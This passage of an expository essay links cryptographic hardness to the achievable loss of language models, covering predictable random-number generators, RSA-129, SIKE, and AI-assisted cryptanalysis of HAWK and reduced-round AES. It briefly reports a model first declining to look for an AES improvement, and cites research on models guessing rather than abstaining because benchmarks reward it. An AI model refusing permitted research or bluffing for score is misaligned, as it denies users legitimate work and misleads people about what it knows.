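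Fortnow proves that, under two conditions, a model that predicts a generator's output at least as well as coin tossing must be close to coin tossing itself. Let *D* now stand for the distribution of the generator's output, *U* for the uniform distribution, and μ for the model's distribution. The conditions are that an efficient circuit can compute μ and that μ gives no string an extremely small probability. Neural networks generally satisfy the second condition because softmax, the formula that produces their final probabilities, never gives a token exactly zero. Under these conditions, if the divergence of *D* from μ is no greater than the divergence of *D* from *U*, then the divergence of *U* from μ is negligible.

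The proof subtracts *n*, the loss from coin tossing, from the model's loss on a string. By assumption, this difference averages zero or less over the generator's outputs. Its average over truly random strings is the divergence of *U* from μ, which can't be negative. If the two averages differed noticeably, the difference in loss could be used to efficiently distinguish the generator's outputs from random strings. Both averages must therefore be close to zero.

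Fortnow's conclusion is stronger than the assumption about the generator might suggest, because it holds even for an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer can easily tell *D* from *U*, since their divergence is *n* minus the length of the seed, but would find almost no difference between *U* and the trained model μ. The best efficient model of a keystream is therefore almost identical to fair coin tosses. If some strings may have extremely small probabilities, a slightly weaker version still holds, in which the total difference between the probabilities under *U* and μ is negligible.

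### Many messages under one key

These theorems assume a fresh random seed. The situation is different with a fixed key, which Fortnow also discusses. Suppose an archive contains millions of random blocks, each preceded by its encryption under the same AES key. An efficient program with the key built in can decrypt each ciphertext and predict the block that follows with zero loss, so the achievable loss on the blocks is zero by definition. The key would take up 256 bits in a network with billions of weights.

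An efficient training process that found this predictor would have broken AES, which is supposed to withstand opponents who hold many pairs of plaintexts and ciphertexts. Fortnow concludes that efficient learning can't always find the best efficient model. Gradient descent also fails on parity, but another efficient method works there, while no efficient method is known for AES. The achievable loss depends on which predictors exist, whether or not training can find them, so the lowest loss that training can reach may be far higher.

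### The RSA-129 message

In RSA, anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but decrypting it takes a secret exponent, which is easy to compute from the two primes whose product is part of that key. In August 1977 Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* introduced the system with a challenge from its inventors. They offered $100 for the message behind a ciphertext and published the 129-digit product they had used to encrypt it. Rivest, one of the inventors, estimated that factoring a 125-digit product would take 40 quadrillion years with the best method and the fastest computers of the time.

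The inventors wrote the message as a number, with 01 for A, 02 for B and so on, and 00 for a space. They raised this number to the power 9,007 and kept the remainder after division by the product. Different messages always give different remainders, so the ciphertext determined even a short message.

It took 17 years for someone to read the message. About 600 volunteers in more than 20 countries used roughly 1,600 machines to collect relations with a sieve for eight months, and the final calculation used a matrix with 569,466 rows. In 1994 the organisers announced the factors and the message, "The magic words are squeamish ossifrage" (an ossifrage is a bearded vulture). Atkins, Graff and colleagues (1995) used the phrase as the title of their paper on the project.

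The announcement, still in the archives of several mailing lists, prints the product, its two primes, the ciphertext, the secret exponent and finally the message. Most of the difficulty for a predictor is in the smaller prime, which has 64 digits, and the ciphertext. Once the predictor has read the smaller prime, it needs only short calculations to get the other prime and the secret exponent. A predictor that can't guess the message loses about 425 bits on the ciphertext. If it can do arithmetic on 129-digit numbers, it can then decrypt the message, which adds nothing to its loss.

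The 1977 scheme was not semantically secure, because anyone could encrypt a guess and compare the result with the published ciphertext. Suppose somebody had correctly guessed that the message was "The magic words are" followed by two words from a dictionary of 100,000. That leaves 10 billion pairs, which a single modern processor core could test in about a day without factoring anything. Current versions of RSA prevent this by adding random data to each message before encrypting it.

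The ciphertext hasn't changed since 1977, but the loss on its message has fallen for two reasons. Computing has become far cheaper, and in 2015 somebody factored the same product in about a day for roughly $30 of rented computing. The message is also on many web pages, so a language model may have memorized it. A model trained only on text from before 1994 would have had to break the cipher or guess the phrase.

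### Asking a model to decrypt

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses encryption to show how computational difficulty can lead a model to make false statements. In its example, two people share a secret key that the model doesn't have. The model is asked "What is the decryption of *c*?", where *c* is the encryption of a randomly chosen message. The paper counts the correct message and "I don't know" as valid responses, and every other message as an error.

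Their argument turns the language model into a judge of proposed decryptions. The judge accepts an answer if the model gives it a probability above 1/(*M* − 1), where *M* is the number of possible messages and *M* − 1 is the number of wrong ones. In a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a secure cipher should keep the judge's accuracy close to 50%. If its accuracy is below (1 + β)/2, the model's error rate is at least

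1 − β − 2/(*M* − 1) − δ.

Here δ is the model's miscalibration, the difference between how often it produces answers above the threshold and how often such answers occur in its training text. For a 128-bit message, if the judge is less than 50.5% accurate (β = 0.01) and δ = 0.02, the error rate is at least 97%.

A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the formula, because the training text in the example always follows the question with a decryption, so such a model has δ = 1 and the lower limit falls below zero. But the model predicts that text very badly, since it gives the actual answers zero probability. The efficient predictor with the lowest loss spreads its probability evenly over all 2¹²⁸ messages, for a loss of 128 bits. An answer generated from that predictor is a random message, which is almost certainly wrong. Training on next-token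 prediction thus favours a false answer here over an honest admission of ignorance.

A reader would also have trouble noticing the error, because checking the decryption of a random message, unlike checking a factorization, generally requires the secret key.

Further training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being right has a slightly higher expected score than abstaining. The researchers propose that tests subtract points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. With a one-point penalty, guessing the decryption would have an expected score of almost exactly −1, compared with 0 for "I don't know".

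## Ciphers and random-number generators that proved predictable

Nobody has proved that any keystream is unpredictable, so confidence in a cipher comes from failed attempts to break it. Many sequences that look random are in fact easy to predict. Among the simplest are those from a linear congruential generator, a common source of random numbers for games and simulations. It computes each number from the previous one by the rule

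*x*ₜ₊₁ = (*a* × *x*ₜ + *c*) mod *m*,

where *a*, *c* and *m* are fixed and "mod *m*" means the remainder after division by *m*. With *a* = 5, *c* = 3, *m* = 16 and a starting value of 1, it gives 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6 and then repeats.

These numbers alternate between odd and even, though they look jumbled, and each is 4 more than the one four places earlier (wrapping round at 16). More generally, if *m* is a power of 2 and the generator goes through all *m* numbers before repeating, the lowest binary digit repeats every 2 numbers, the next every 4, the next every 8, and so on.

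Someone who knows *m* needs only three consecutive numbers from such a generator to find *a* and *c*. In the example, the first two changes are 7 and 3. Each change is *a* times the previous one, so 7*a* leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 16, which means *a* is 5. A short program can therefore predict every number from the fourth onwards with no loss.

Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained small transformers on such sequences without giving them the rule, then tested them on values of *a* and *c* absent from training. For *m* = 2,048, a one-layer network could learn the task. Two-layer networks reached 100% accuracy for moduli up to 2³², or about 4.3 billion. The number of earlier values they needed grew roughly as the fourth root of *m*, so a modulus 16 times as large required about twice as many.

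The researchers then found that the single-layer network had learned to represent numbers in binary, although it received each number as one token with no indication of its digits. To predict each number, it looked back by the largest power of 2 that the sequence so far allowed, copied the low binary digits that repeat at that distance, and worked out the high digits from other earlier numbers. Its accuracy therefore jumped at positions 2, 4, 8 and so on.

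A harder version of the task also varied *m*. The networks then needed at least three layers and could handle new moduli up to 2¹⁶, though less accurately. Part of one network estimated *m* by attending to the largest numbers seen so far, since every number in the sequence is smaller than *m*.

These networks used far more of the sequence than an algebraic solution requires. They could learn the task because partial knowledge already lowers the loss. Learning only that the numbers alternate between odd and even lowers it by one bit per number, whereas learning 56 of the 64 rounds of SHA-256 doesn't lower it at all.

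### Scrambled generators

The default generator in NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical work, hides these repeating digits. It is a permuted congruential generator, which runs the same rule on a hidden state but outputs only a scrambled part of it. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) mostly studied small versions of the variant NumPy uses. With a 16-bit state, the generator compares the upper 8 bits with the lower 8 and writes a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 elsewhere. It then rotates the result by an amount that depends on the top three bits of the state.

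Scrambling helps a generator pass statistical tests. Permuted generators pass a demanding set of tests called BigCrush with a 49-bit state, while plain linear ones need 88 bits. But BigCrush is a fixed set of tests, and a cryptographic generator has to pass every efficient test.

Transformers also learned to predict the scrambled output for new values of *a* and *c*. They exceeded 90% accuracy after about ½√*m* outputs, which is 128 for a 16-bit state and 1,024 for a 22-bit one, the largest that Tao and Barkeshli tried. In another experiment, a network given only the top bit of each number from a plain 16-bit generator predicted the 256th bit with 95% accuracy. If it gave its prediction a probability of 0.95, its loss would be about 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss.

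Training became difficult as the generator's state grew, and from 20 bits upwards, networks trained from scratch made almost no progress within the training allowed. At these sizes, training succeeded only when it started from a network trained on a smaller generator and included some of that generator's sequences early on.

NumPy's generator has a 128-bit state. If the square-root pattern continued, a network would need about 2⁶³ outputs, or 9 billion billion, before it could predict the next one. In 2020 Charles Bouillaguet and colleagues recovered the generator's hidden state from only 64 outputs (512 bytes), using at most 20,000 hours of processor time. They guessed some of the hidden bits and found the others by solving problems on small lattices. They had the advantage of knowing *a*, which is public in NumPy's case, but the comparison still shows that a neural network's failure to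 predict a sequence is weak evidence that the sequence is secure.

The Mersenne Twister, another common generator, has a much larger state of 19,937 bits. But each output bit is a sum modulo 2 of state bits, so 624 consecutive 32-bit outputs give enough equations to solve for the whole state. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy for transformers trained on Mersenne Twister outputs shortened to 8, 12 or 16 bits.

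### Rules 15, 30 and 54

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at once according to a fixed rule. A cell's new value depends only on its own old value and those of its two neighbours, so there are 256 possible rules. Finzi and colleagues started with random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times to each, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Each dataset had 100 million tokens.

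| Rule | New value of a cell | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Loss falls rapidly to its lowest level |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's value, reversed if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | No progress |
| 54 | Its own old value, reversed if either neighbour is 1 | Loss keeps falling slowly |

Rule 15 is easy to predict because its reversals cancel after an even number of steps. If the ends of the row are joined, 48 steps move the whole row 48 places to the right. Rule 54 mixes disorder with recurring patterns, and a model can learn more of these patterns as training continues.

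An ordinary program can calculate the final row of rule 30 in this experiment with 3,072 cell updates, which takes a few microseconds, so an efficient predictor has no loss on it. Finzi and colleagues describe rule 30's output as intractable to predict with limited computation, but the limit here is specific to the networks. The models apparently failed because the answer depends on a long chain of steps, which is much the same reason they fail to predict a hash from its plaintext. In another of the paper's experiments, a transformer did learn eight steps of rule 30.

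In the mid-1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram also proposed using Rule 30 as a cipher, with the successive values of one cell as the keystream and the starting row as the key. Willi Meier and Othmar Staffelbach broke it in 1991 for keys of 300 to 500 bits, using small computers. Under Rule 30, a cell's old and new values, together with its right neighbour's old value, determine its left neighbour's old value. An attacker who has the keystream and guesses the values of the cell to the right of the keystream cell can therefore work out the values to the left. Many starting rows give the same values in that right-hand cell, so the attacker needs far fewer guesses than there are keys.

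### MD5

Rivest published MD5 in 1992. Its hashes have 128 bits, so finding a collision (two messages with the same hash) by trial and error takes about 2⁶⁴ attempts. In August 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues announced a method that found one in about an hour on a large IBM computer. Later versions run in less than a second on a laptop.

Wang's team chose two messages that differed in only a few bits and traced how the difference spread through the 64 rounds. If certain register bits take the right values along the way, the first block leaves a small, known difference in the registers and the second block cancels it. The team could satisfy most of these conditions by adjusting the messages and left the rest to chance.

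The method doesn't help with preimages, because it depends on choosing both messages. The best published preimage attack on MD5, by Yu Sasaki and Kazumaro Aoki in 2009, takes about 2^123.4 operations instead of 2^128. At the Bitcoin network's rate of nearly 2^70 attempts a second, that would take nearly 400 million years.

MD5 is no longer safe for commitments, but predicting a random key from its MD5 hash is hardly easier than it was in 1992.

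### SIKE

The encryption scheme SIKE failed much more completely. It was a candidate for a new American standard that would withstand quantum computers, and in July 2022 NIST advanced it to the fourth round of its selection. Later that month, eleven years after the method behind SIKE became public, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium released a program that recovered a secret key for SIKE's smallest proposed parameters in 62 minutes on a single processor core. The largest parameters took less than a day.

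SIKE uses elliptic curves, which are equations whose solutions, called points, can be added together. The secret key describes a path from one curve to another through a chain of maps that preserve this addition. For the smallest parameters, the chain has 137 steps with about three choices at each, giving roughly 2²¹⁷ possible paths. The public key gives the final curve and the results of applying the path to certain points, because the two people communicating need this information to agree on a shared key.

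The extra points made the attack possible. Castryck and Decru guessed a small part of the path, then used the points to combine two curves into a two-dimensional object and followed a chain of maps from it. A theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997 shows that the final object splits back into two curves if the guess is right, which almost never happens if the guess is wrong. An attacker can therefore test the path a few steps at a time instead of having to guess all of it at once.

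Suppose a page lists SIKE public keys, each followed by its secret key, and a predictor can run for an hour on one processor core for each line. Before July 2022, any known predictor within that limit would have had a loss of well over 100 bits on each secret key, but after that a known predictor could reach zero. The lowest achievable loss, counting predictors nobody has thought of yet, had been zero all along, and people had overestimated it for eleven years.

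### Language models as codebreakers

Language models can read messages in many old ciphers. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which GPT-4 unscrambled 77% of texts in simple ciphers such as the Caesar cipher, which moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. The paper's own test set ranges from Caesar and Morse code to RSA and AES.

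*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., 2026) gave models a much harder test with 191 schemes, most of them unsuccessful candidates from four NIST competitions. A model received a scheme's source code and had two hours to write a program that recovered a secret key, forged a message, found a collision or won a similar security game. The benchmark then ran the program against fresh keys, so a plausible but incorrect argument received no credit.

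Five recent models each broke between 32 and 42 of the 49 schemes with known practical attacks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did best, and with sixteen hours per scheme it broke 47, including SIKE, which it broke using Castryck and Decru's attack. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke only nine.

The models may have memorized some of these attacks during training. Fluri and colleagues therefore looked closely at AIMer, a signature scheme whose best attack appeared in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. Some models recovered the secret by a simpler method when given the results of 25 or more related calculations, but none found the published method, which needs only 11.

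The other 142 schemes had no known attack that was practical within the test's limits. The models broke 14 of these at full strength, but ten of the breaks exploited errors in the published code and two exploited gaps in the specification. The remaining two were flaws in the design that, as far as the researchers know, nobody had reported before:

- **SpoC** normally scrambles its internal state before processing a message, but one version skips this step when there is nothing to encrypt. Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 independently found that two queries reveal the state after a single scrambling. The scrambling is reversible, so an attacker can run it backwards and read the 128-bit key.
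- **KINDI** omits a standard safety check because its designers had published a proof that it was unnecessary. The proof assumed that only one ciphertext could decrypt to a given result. Mythos 5 found that slightly altered ciphertexts sometimes decrypt to the same result, and used this to recover the secret key.

No model broke full AES or the widely used cipher ChaCha.

Other AI-assisted work has also found more mistakes in how hard problems are used than fast ways to solve them. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) had AI agents look for attacks and then reviewed their results. Eight published constructions failed, including a commitment scheme in which one commitment could be opened to any message. In every case, the error was in what the designers had built on a hardness assumption, and none of the attacks broke the assumption itself.

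### HAWK and seven-round AES

The designers of HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, have confirmed a significant AI-assisted attack on it. Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) that Claude Mythos Preview had helped find the weakness. Forging a HAWK signature requires finding a hidden transformation between two lattices. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that an additional symmetry of the lattice would roughly halve the number of dimensions an attacker had to search, but nobody knew how to find a suitable one. The model found a way to compute one from the public key.

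The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026) reports that the estimated work needed to break HAWK-256, a deliberately weak version intended as a target for cryptanalysts, fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations. Anthropic's program recovers a working key in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. For HAWK-512, one of the versions meant for real use, the estimate fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still far too many operations to carry out. HAWK's designers confirmed the finding, according to Хакер's *ИИ-модель Mythos обнаружила недостаток в постквантовом алгоритме HAWK* (2026). ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* reports that they withdrew the scheme from NIST's competition the next day because repairing it would have made it too large or slow to compete.

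Anthropic also announced a faster attack on AES-128 reduced to seven of its ten rounds. The previous attack worked forwards from the plaintext and backwards from the ciphertext and compared the results in the middle, which required trying all 256 values of one byte. Mythos Preview found a quantity that stays the same whatever the value of that byte, so the attacker can compare results without guessing the byte. Anthropic estimates this makes the attack 200 to 800 times faster.

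The AES result is less well confirmed than the HAWK result because the attack needs about 2¹⁰⁵ chosen plaintexts, so nobody can run it in full. Anthropic's researchers tested its parts separately and ran the whole method only on a small imitation of AES with a 24-bit key. Two of them took nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*, the model had at first declined to look for an improvement, replying that AES was "just genuinely hard". The cryptographer Matthew Green called the two results "very different in quality" in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). In Хакер's summary of his views, the model successfully combined existing methods but invented nothing fundamentally new. That doesn't make such attacks less dangerous, since Castryck and Decru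 also relied on an existing theorem.

### Why cryptographers trust the remaining schemes

The main evidence that a cipher is secure is that many skilled people have tried to break it and published how far they got. Researchers usually attack versions with fewer rounds to see how the difficulty grows as rounds are added. For the best attacks on AES, Fluri and colleagues give figures of about 2¹⁶ operations for five rounds, 2⁴⁰ for six and 2¹⁰⁰ for seven. The best known attack on all ten rounds of AES-128, from 2011, takes about 2¹²⁶ operations, which is still a quarter as many as trying every key.

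The table compares some of the attacks they list with the work of trying every key.

| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Operations | Trying every key |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 | 2⁹⁹ | 2¹²⁸ |
| ChaCha | 7 of 20 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁵⁶ |
| Speck-32/64 | 14 of 22 | 2⁶¹ | 2⁶⁴ |
| Present-80 | 29 of 31 | 2⁷⁹ | 2⁸⁰ |

ChaCha has a wide safety margin and Present-80 a narrow one, measured by the number of rounds that no known attack reaches. This count is only a rough guide, because a new idea might break several rounds at once. It also doesn't apply to schemes such as SIKE and RSA, which have no rounds.

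NIST's competitions give some idea of how often new designs fail. Of the 183 candidates in Fluri and colleagues' collection, 47, about a quarter, have known attacks practical enough for the main test. NIST had eliminated all of these except SIKE by the end of the second round. Another candidate, Rainbow, reached the third round before Ward Beullens showed in 2022 how to recover a key on a laptop in a weekend. A scheme that survives several rounds is therefore much safer than a new one, though it can still fail.

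Some schemes come with a proof that breaking them would solve a well-studied problem. If the proof is correct, cryptographers can concentrate on a few problems instead of hundreds of designs. KINDI's proof was incorrect. Even when the proof is correct, the hardness of the underlying problem remains a conjecture. Factoring has the longest history of these problems.

The conjecture that some text is infeasible to predict is much safer than the assumption that any particular scheme is secure. Factoring, AES and SHA-256 have little mathematics in common, so a fast factoring algorithm would not break the other two. In the 1980s Leonid Levin described a specific function, built by combining all short programs, that is one-way if any one-way function exists. It is far too inefficient to use, but an attacker who broke every scheme in current use would still have to invert it to refute the conjecture.

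## The gap between ideal and achievable loss

A product followed by its prime factors, a hash followed by its plaintext and an RSA ciphertext followed by its message are all written the same way. The writer starts with a secret *X*, applies a quickly computed function *f*, and prints *f*(*X*) before *X*. A predictor with unlimited computation can try every possible *X* and keep any that gives the printed value. If *f* is one-way, an efficient predictor can't do this, and the definition of a one-way function sets a lower limit on that predictor's loss.

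### From inversion to loss

The derivation is simplest for a one-way permutation *f*, a one-way function that maps *n*-bit strings to *n*-bit strings and never gives two inputs the same output. RSA encryption under a fixed public key is similar, since it rearranges the numbers below the product. If *X* is a random string, *f*(*X*) is equally random, so the ideal loss is *n* bits on *f*(*X*) and zero on *X*.

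Suppose an efficient predictor has read *f*(*X*). Let *q* be the probability it gives to the true *X*, so that its loss on *X* is −log₂ *q*. The value of *q* varies with *X*, and the bound comes from its average:

1. Anyone can use the predictor to try to invert *f*. They give it *f*(*X*) and draw *n* bits, one after another, according to its probabilities. The result is the true *X* with probability *q*. The average of *q* over all *X* is therefore the chance that this method inverts *f*.
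2. The method runs in polynomial time because the predictor does. Since *f* is one-way, the average of *q* must be negligible. For every constant *c*, it is below 1/*n*^*c* once *n* is large enough.
3. Jensen's inequality implies that the average of −log₂ *q* is at least −log₂ of the average of *q*. For example, if *q* is 1/2 for half the strings and 1/8 for the rest, the average loss is 2 bits. The average of *q* is 5/16, and −log₂(5/16) is only about 1.68.
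4. The average loss on *X* is therefore more than *c* log₂ *n* bits for every *c*, once *n* is large enough.

All of this is excess loss, because the ideal loss on *X* is zero.

The same reasoning works for a fixed length and a fixed budget. If no program within the budget can invert *f* with probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰, then any predictor that could run as part of a program within that budget has an average loss of at least 100 bits on *X*.

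The general bound is much lower than the *n*-bit loss from blind guessing, because the definition of a one-way function rules out only inversion probabilities that shrink no faster than some power of 1/*n*. A function would still count as one-way if the best efficient method inverted it with probability 1/*n*^(log₂ *n*). At *n* = 1,024 that probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the bound would be 100 bits, compared with 1,024 for blind guessing.

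The bound from Jensen's inequality can also understate the loss. Suppose a predictor recovers *X* with certainty for 1% of 128-bit strings and guesses blindly for the others. The average of *q* is about 0.01, which gives a bound of 6.6 bits, but the true average loss is nearly 127 bits. A function with this weakness isn't one-way, but most of the text it produces would still be as hard to predict as before.

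The bound also covers functions that give several inputs the same output, if we count excess loss instead of total loss. For these functions, the ideal predictor divides its probability among all the inputs that produce the given output. If an efficient predictor gives those inputs a total probability of *s*, its excess loss on that line is at least −log₂ *s*, however it divides *s* among them. The average of *s* is the chance of finding any preimage, and steps 2 to 4 apply as before.

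### The same pair in both orders

Finzi and colleagues use this bound to prove that the order of a text affects its time-bounded entropy. Let *Y* = *f*(*X*), and let *H*ₚ stand for time-bounded entropy with polynomial time. For every *c* and all sufficiently large *n*,

*H*ₚ(*Y*) + *H*ₚ(*X* given *Y*) > *H*ₚ(*X*) + *H*ₚ(*Y* given *X*) + *c* log₂ *n*.

For Shannon entropy, the two totals would be equal. *H*ₚ(*X*) and *H*ₚ(*Y*) are both within a constant of *n*, because both strings are uniformly random. *H*ₚ(*Y* given *X*) is at most a constant, because a short program can compute *f* and give the right answer probability 1. But *H*ₚ(*X* given *Y*) exceeds every multiple of log₂ *n*, for the reason just given.

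A corollary concerns Bayes' rule, which requires that

*P*(*x*) × *P*(*y* given *x*) = *P*(*y*) × *P*(*x* given *y*).

Both sides are the probability of the same pair, computed in different orders. Suppose an efficient model can predict in either order and, in the forward order, has an average loss of at most *n* + ε on *X* and at most ε on *f*(*X*) after it. Finzi and colleagues prove that for every *c* and large enough *n*, there is some *x* for which the left side is more than *n*^*c*/2^(2ε) times the right side. The average logarithm of this ratio is also more than *c* log₂ *n* − 2ε, so the violation isn't confined to one string.

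For example, a model might be able to compute a permutation *f* of 256-bit strings but do no better than chance at inverting it. It then gives each pair (*X*, *f*(*X*)) a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ × 1 in the forward order, where *X* comes first, but 2⁻²⁵⁶ × 2⁻²⁵⁶, or 2⁻⁵¹², when *f*(*X*) comes first. The model could satisfy Bayes' rule by treating both strings as unrelated random bits, which gives 2⁻⁵¹² in both orders, but its forward loss on *f*(*X*) would then rise from zero to 256 bits. An efficient model that predicts the forward direction well therefore can't be consistent across the two orders, however much it is trained.

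### Experiments on order

In *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (2024), Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler trained models to predict ordinary writing forwards and backwards. The forward models had a slightly lower loss, and the difference was consistent across languages and model sizes.

Reversing a text leaves its ideal loss unchanged, so the backward model's excess loss is at least the difference between the backward and forward models' losses. This bound is useful because nobody knows the ideal loss on English precisely enough to measure excess loss directly. The comparison doesn't show that every efficient predictor must do worse backwards, since another network or a longer training run might close the gap.

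Finzi and colleagues tested both orders on the cellular automaton Rule 30, joining the ends of the row to form a ring and applying the rule eight times. A transformer's loss reached the Shannon entropy when the starting row came first, but stayed above it for the larger rings when the final row came first. They also wrote a program for the forward calculation in RASP-L, a language designed to describe what transformers can compute.

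They treat Rule 30 as a conjectured one-way function, but eight steps are easy to undo by working from right to left, as in Meier and Staffelbach's attack on Wolfram's cipher. A program guesses two neighbouring cells in the previous row and works out the others one by one round the ring. Each step has only four guesses, and a guess fails if the values worked out on returning to the two guessed cells don't match it. Repeating this eight times produces at most 65,536 starting rows, and usually far fewer. An efficient predictor could therefore find every starting row that fits, and the experiment shows only that these transformers didn't learn to do so.

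The third test used games from the chess site Lichess. One version listed the moves and then the final position, which is easy to compute from the moves. The other gave the position first, so a model had to work out which moves could have led to it. Models of up to 160 million parameters had a higher loss when the position came first, although the difference disappeared at small training budgets. Finzi and colleagues suggest that small models learn only surface patterns common to both versions.

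The position-first version also had higher epiplexity, a measure of learnable structure. A model can therefore learn more from text with a larger excess loss, at least when the reverse calculation is difficult but feasible. The output of a pseudorandom generator, by contrast, has a large excess loss but almost constant epiplexity.

### Compression without prediction

A good predictor always provides a good compressor, because arithmetic coding gives each text a code at most 2 bits longer than the predictor's log loss on that text. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) proves that a good compressor also provides a good predictor if it preserves dictionary order, but that this can fail badly for other compressors if one-way functions exist.

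Any compressor implicitly assigns probabilities to texts. If a text has a code of *k* bits, random bits begin with that code with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so decoding random bits produces the text with at least that probability. A compressor whose average code length is close to the entropy therefore defines a nearly ideal distribution.

Calculating the probability of the next token is the hard part, because it requires adding up the probabilities of all texts that begin with the tokens so far, then doing the same with each possible next token added. If the compressor preserves order, the codes for all texts with the same beginning form one unbroken range. A predictor can find each end of that range by binary search, which halves the remaining possibilities at every step and so takes about 256 steps for 256-bit codes. If the compressor scrambles the order, those texts may be scattered among 2²⁵⁶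 codes, with no quick way to count them.

The counterexample by Mazor and colleagues uses a pseudorandom generator *g* that stretches *n* random bits into 2*n*. The source picks a random seed *x* and prints *g*(*x*) followed by *x*. A program can compress this text by keeping only the seed, and restore it by running *g* on the seed. Both steps are quick, and the compressed text is exactly *n* bits long, which is the entropy of the source.

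A predictor must assign probabilities to *g*(*x*) before it reaches the seed. For any ε above zero, every efficient predictor has an excess loss of at least (1 − ε)*n* bits on this source, once *n* is large enough. The text has 3*n* bits, so the excess is at least about a third of its length. If the seed came first, an efficient predictor could compute *g*(*x*) from it, and there would be no excess.

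With *n* = 256, the text is 768 bits long and its ideal loss is 256 bits. If *g* is secure, an efficient predictor loses about 512 bits on the first part. It also loses some bits on the seed, even though the first part almost always determines the seed. Assigning probability 1/2 to every bit would lose 768 bits, so the lowest excess over the ideal loss that an efficient predictor can reach is between about 256 and 512 bits.

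The proof turns a predictor that does better into a test that breaks the generator, much as in the bound on time-bounded entropy. The test accepts a 2*n*-bit string if the predictor gives it a probability at least 2^*c* times as high as uniform guessing would. It therefore accepts a truly random string with probability at most 2^(−*c*). But if the excess loss were below (1 − ε)*n*, the predictor would have to give many genuine outputs a high probability, and the test would accept a fraction of them close to ε/2 or higher. With ε = 0.1 and *c* = 5, it would accept about 5% or more of the generator's outputs but at most 3.1% of random strings, a difference that no efficient test should be able to detect.

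Mazor and colleagues also use order to explain why language models compress well, while predictors built from ordinary compression programs have performed poorly. This explanation is plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish it, because an artificial source that prints its own seed last has little in common with the files people usually compress. Mazor and colleagues mention that the best language models use far more computation than the best compression programs, which could also explain the difference.

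### Achievable loss as pseudoentropy

Cryptographers study achievable loss under the name next-bit pseudoentropy, which is roughly the total entropy that a text's bits appear to have when an efficient test is given each bit together with all the bits before it. Mazor and colleagues use a 2012 theorem by Salil Vadhan and Colin Jia Zheng to show that this quantity equals the lowest loss an efficient predictor can reach, apart from a difference that shrinks faster than any power of 1/*n*.

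The weak logarithmic bound matters because the pair *f*(*X*), *X* can be used to build a pseudorandom generator. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby showed how to build one from any efficiently generated source whose pseudoentropy is noticeably higher than its true entropy. Haitner and colleagues note that Vadhan and Zheng later also worked with this pair, in a simpler construction. The excess loss on the pair may be only slightly more than logarithmic, but the generator's output has an excess loss proportional to its length.

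### If one-way functions did not exist

If efficient programs could invert every efficiently computable function, they could also predict almost any efficiently generated text nearly as well as the ideal predictor. Mazor and colleagues credit the underlying result to a 1989 paper by Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby.

A text-generating program turns a string *r* of random bits into text. For a list of hashes and keys, *r* contains the keys. Given the beginning of the text, a predictor could use an inverter to find a string *r* that produces it, then run the program on *r* to get the next bit. Repeating this many times would give the frequency of each possible next bit.

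This works only if the inverter samples fairly. Many strings may produce the same beginning, and an inverter that always returned the same one would give misleading frequencies. Impagliazzo and Luby therefore invert a function that outputs the beginning of the text together with some bits of a randomly chosen hash of *r*. Changing the target for these bits usually changes *r*, so repeated inversions sample the possible strings almost evenly.

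With probability at least 1 − ε, the resulting predictor's estimate is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true probability of the next bit. The error ε can be as small as one over any chosen polynomial in the length of the text.

Mazor and colleagues state their version in terms of statistical distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A small statistical distance doesn't guarantee a small log loss, because the predictor might give probability zero to a rare text that then appears, which makes the loss infinite. Mixing a little uniform guessing into the predictor prevents this. For a text of *m* bits, if the statistical distance and the share of uniform guessing are both 1/*m*², the excess loss is about 2/*m* bits. If one-way functions didn't exist, the gap on efficiently generated text would therefore almost disappear.

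Impagliazzo and Luby's predictor uses the program that generates the text. In 1990 Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin gave a related result, known as universal extrapolation, for a predictor that isn't given that program. Fortnow cites later work by Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima on learning distributions in a world without cryptography, and notes that this work covers only sources with a relatively small initial state.

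Together, these results show that a large gap exists on some efficiently generated source if and only if one-way functions exist. Because a function might be hard to invert at infinitely many input lengths but easy at the others, Mazor and colleagues state the equivalence for "infinitely-often" one-way functions, with a gap that may also appear only at infinitely many lengths.

### What remains unproved

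Nobody has proved that any efficiently generated text has a large gap for every polynomial-time predictor. Such a proof would show that P does not equal NP, as would a proof that one-way functions exist. If P equalled NP, an efficient program could invert every efficiently computable function, and the predictor just described would work.

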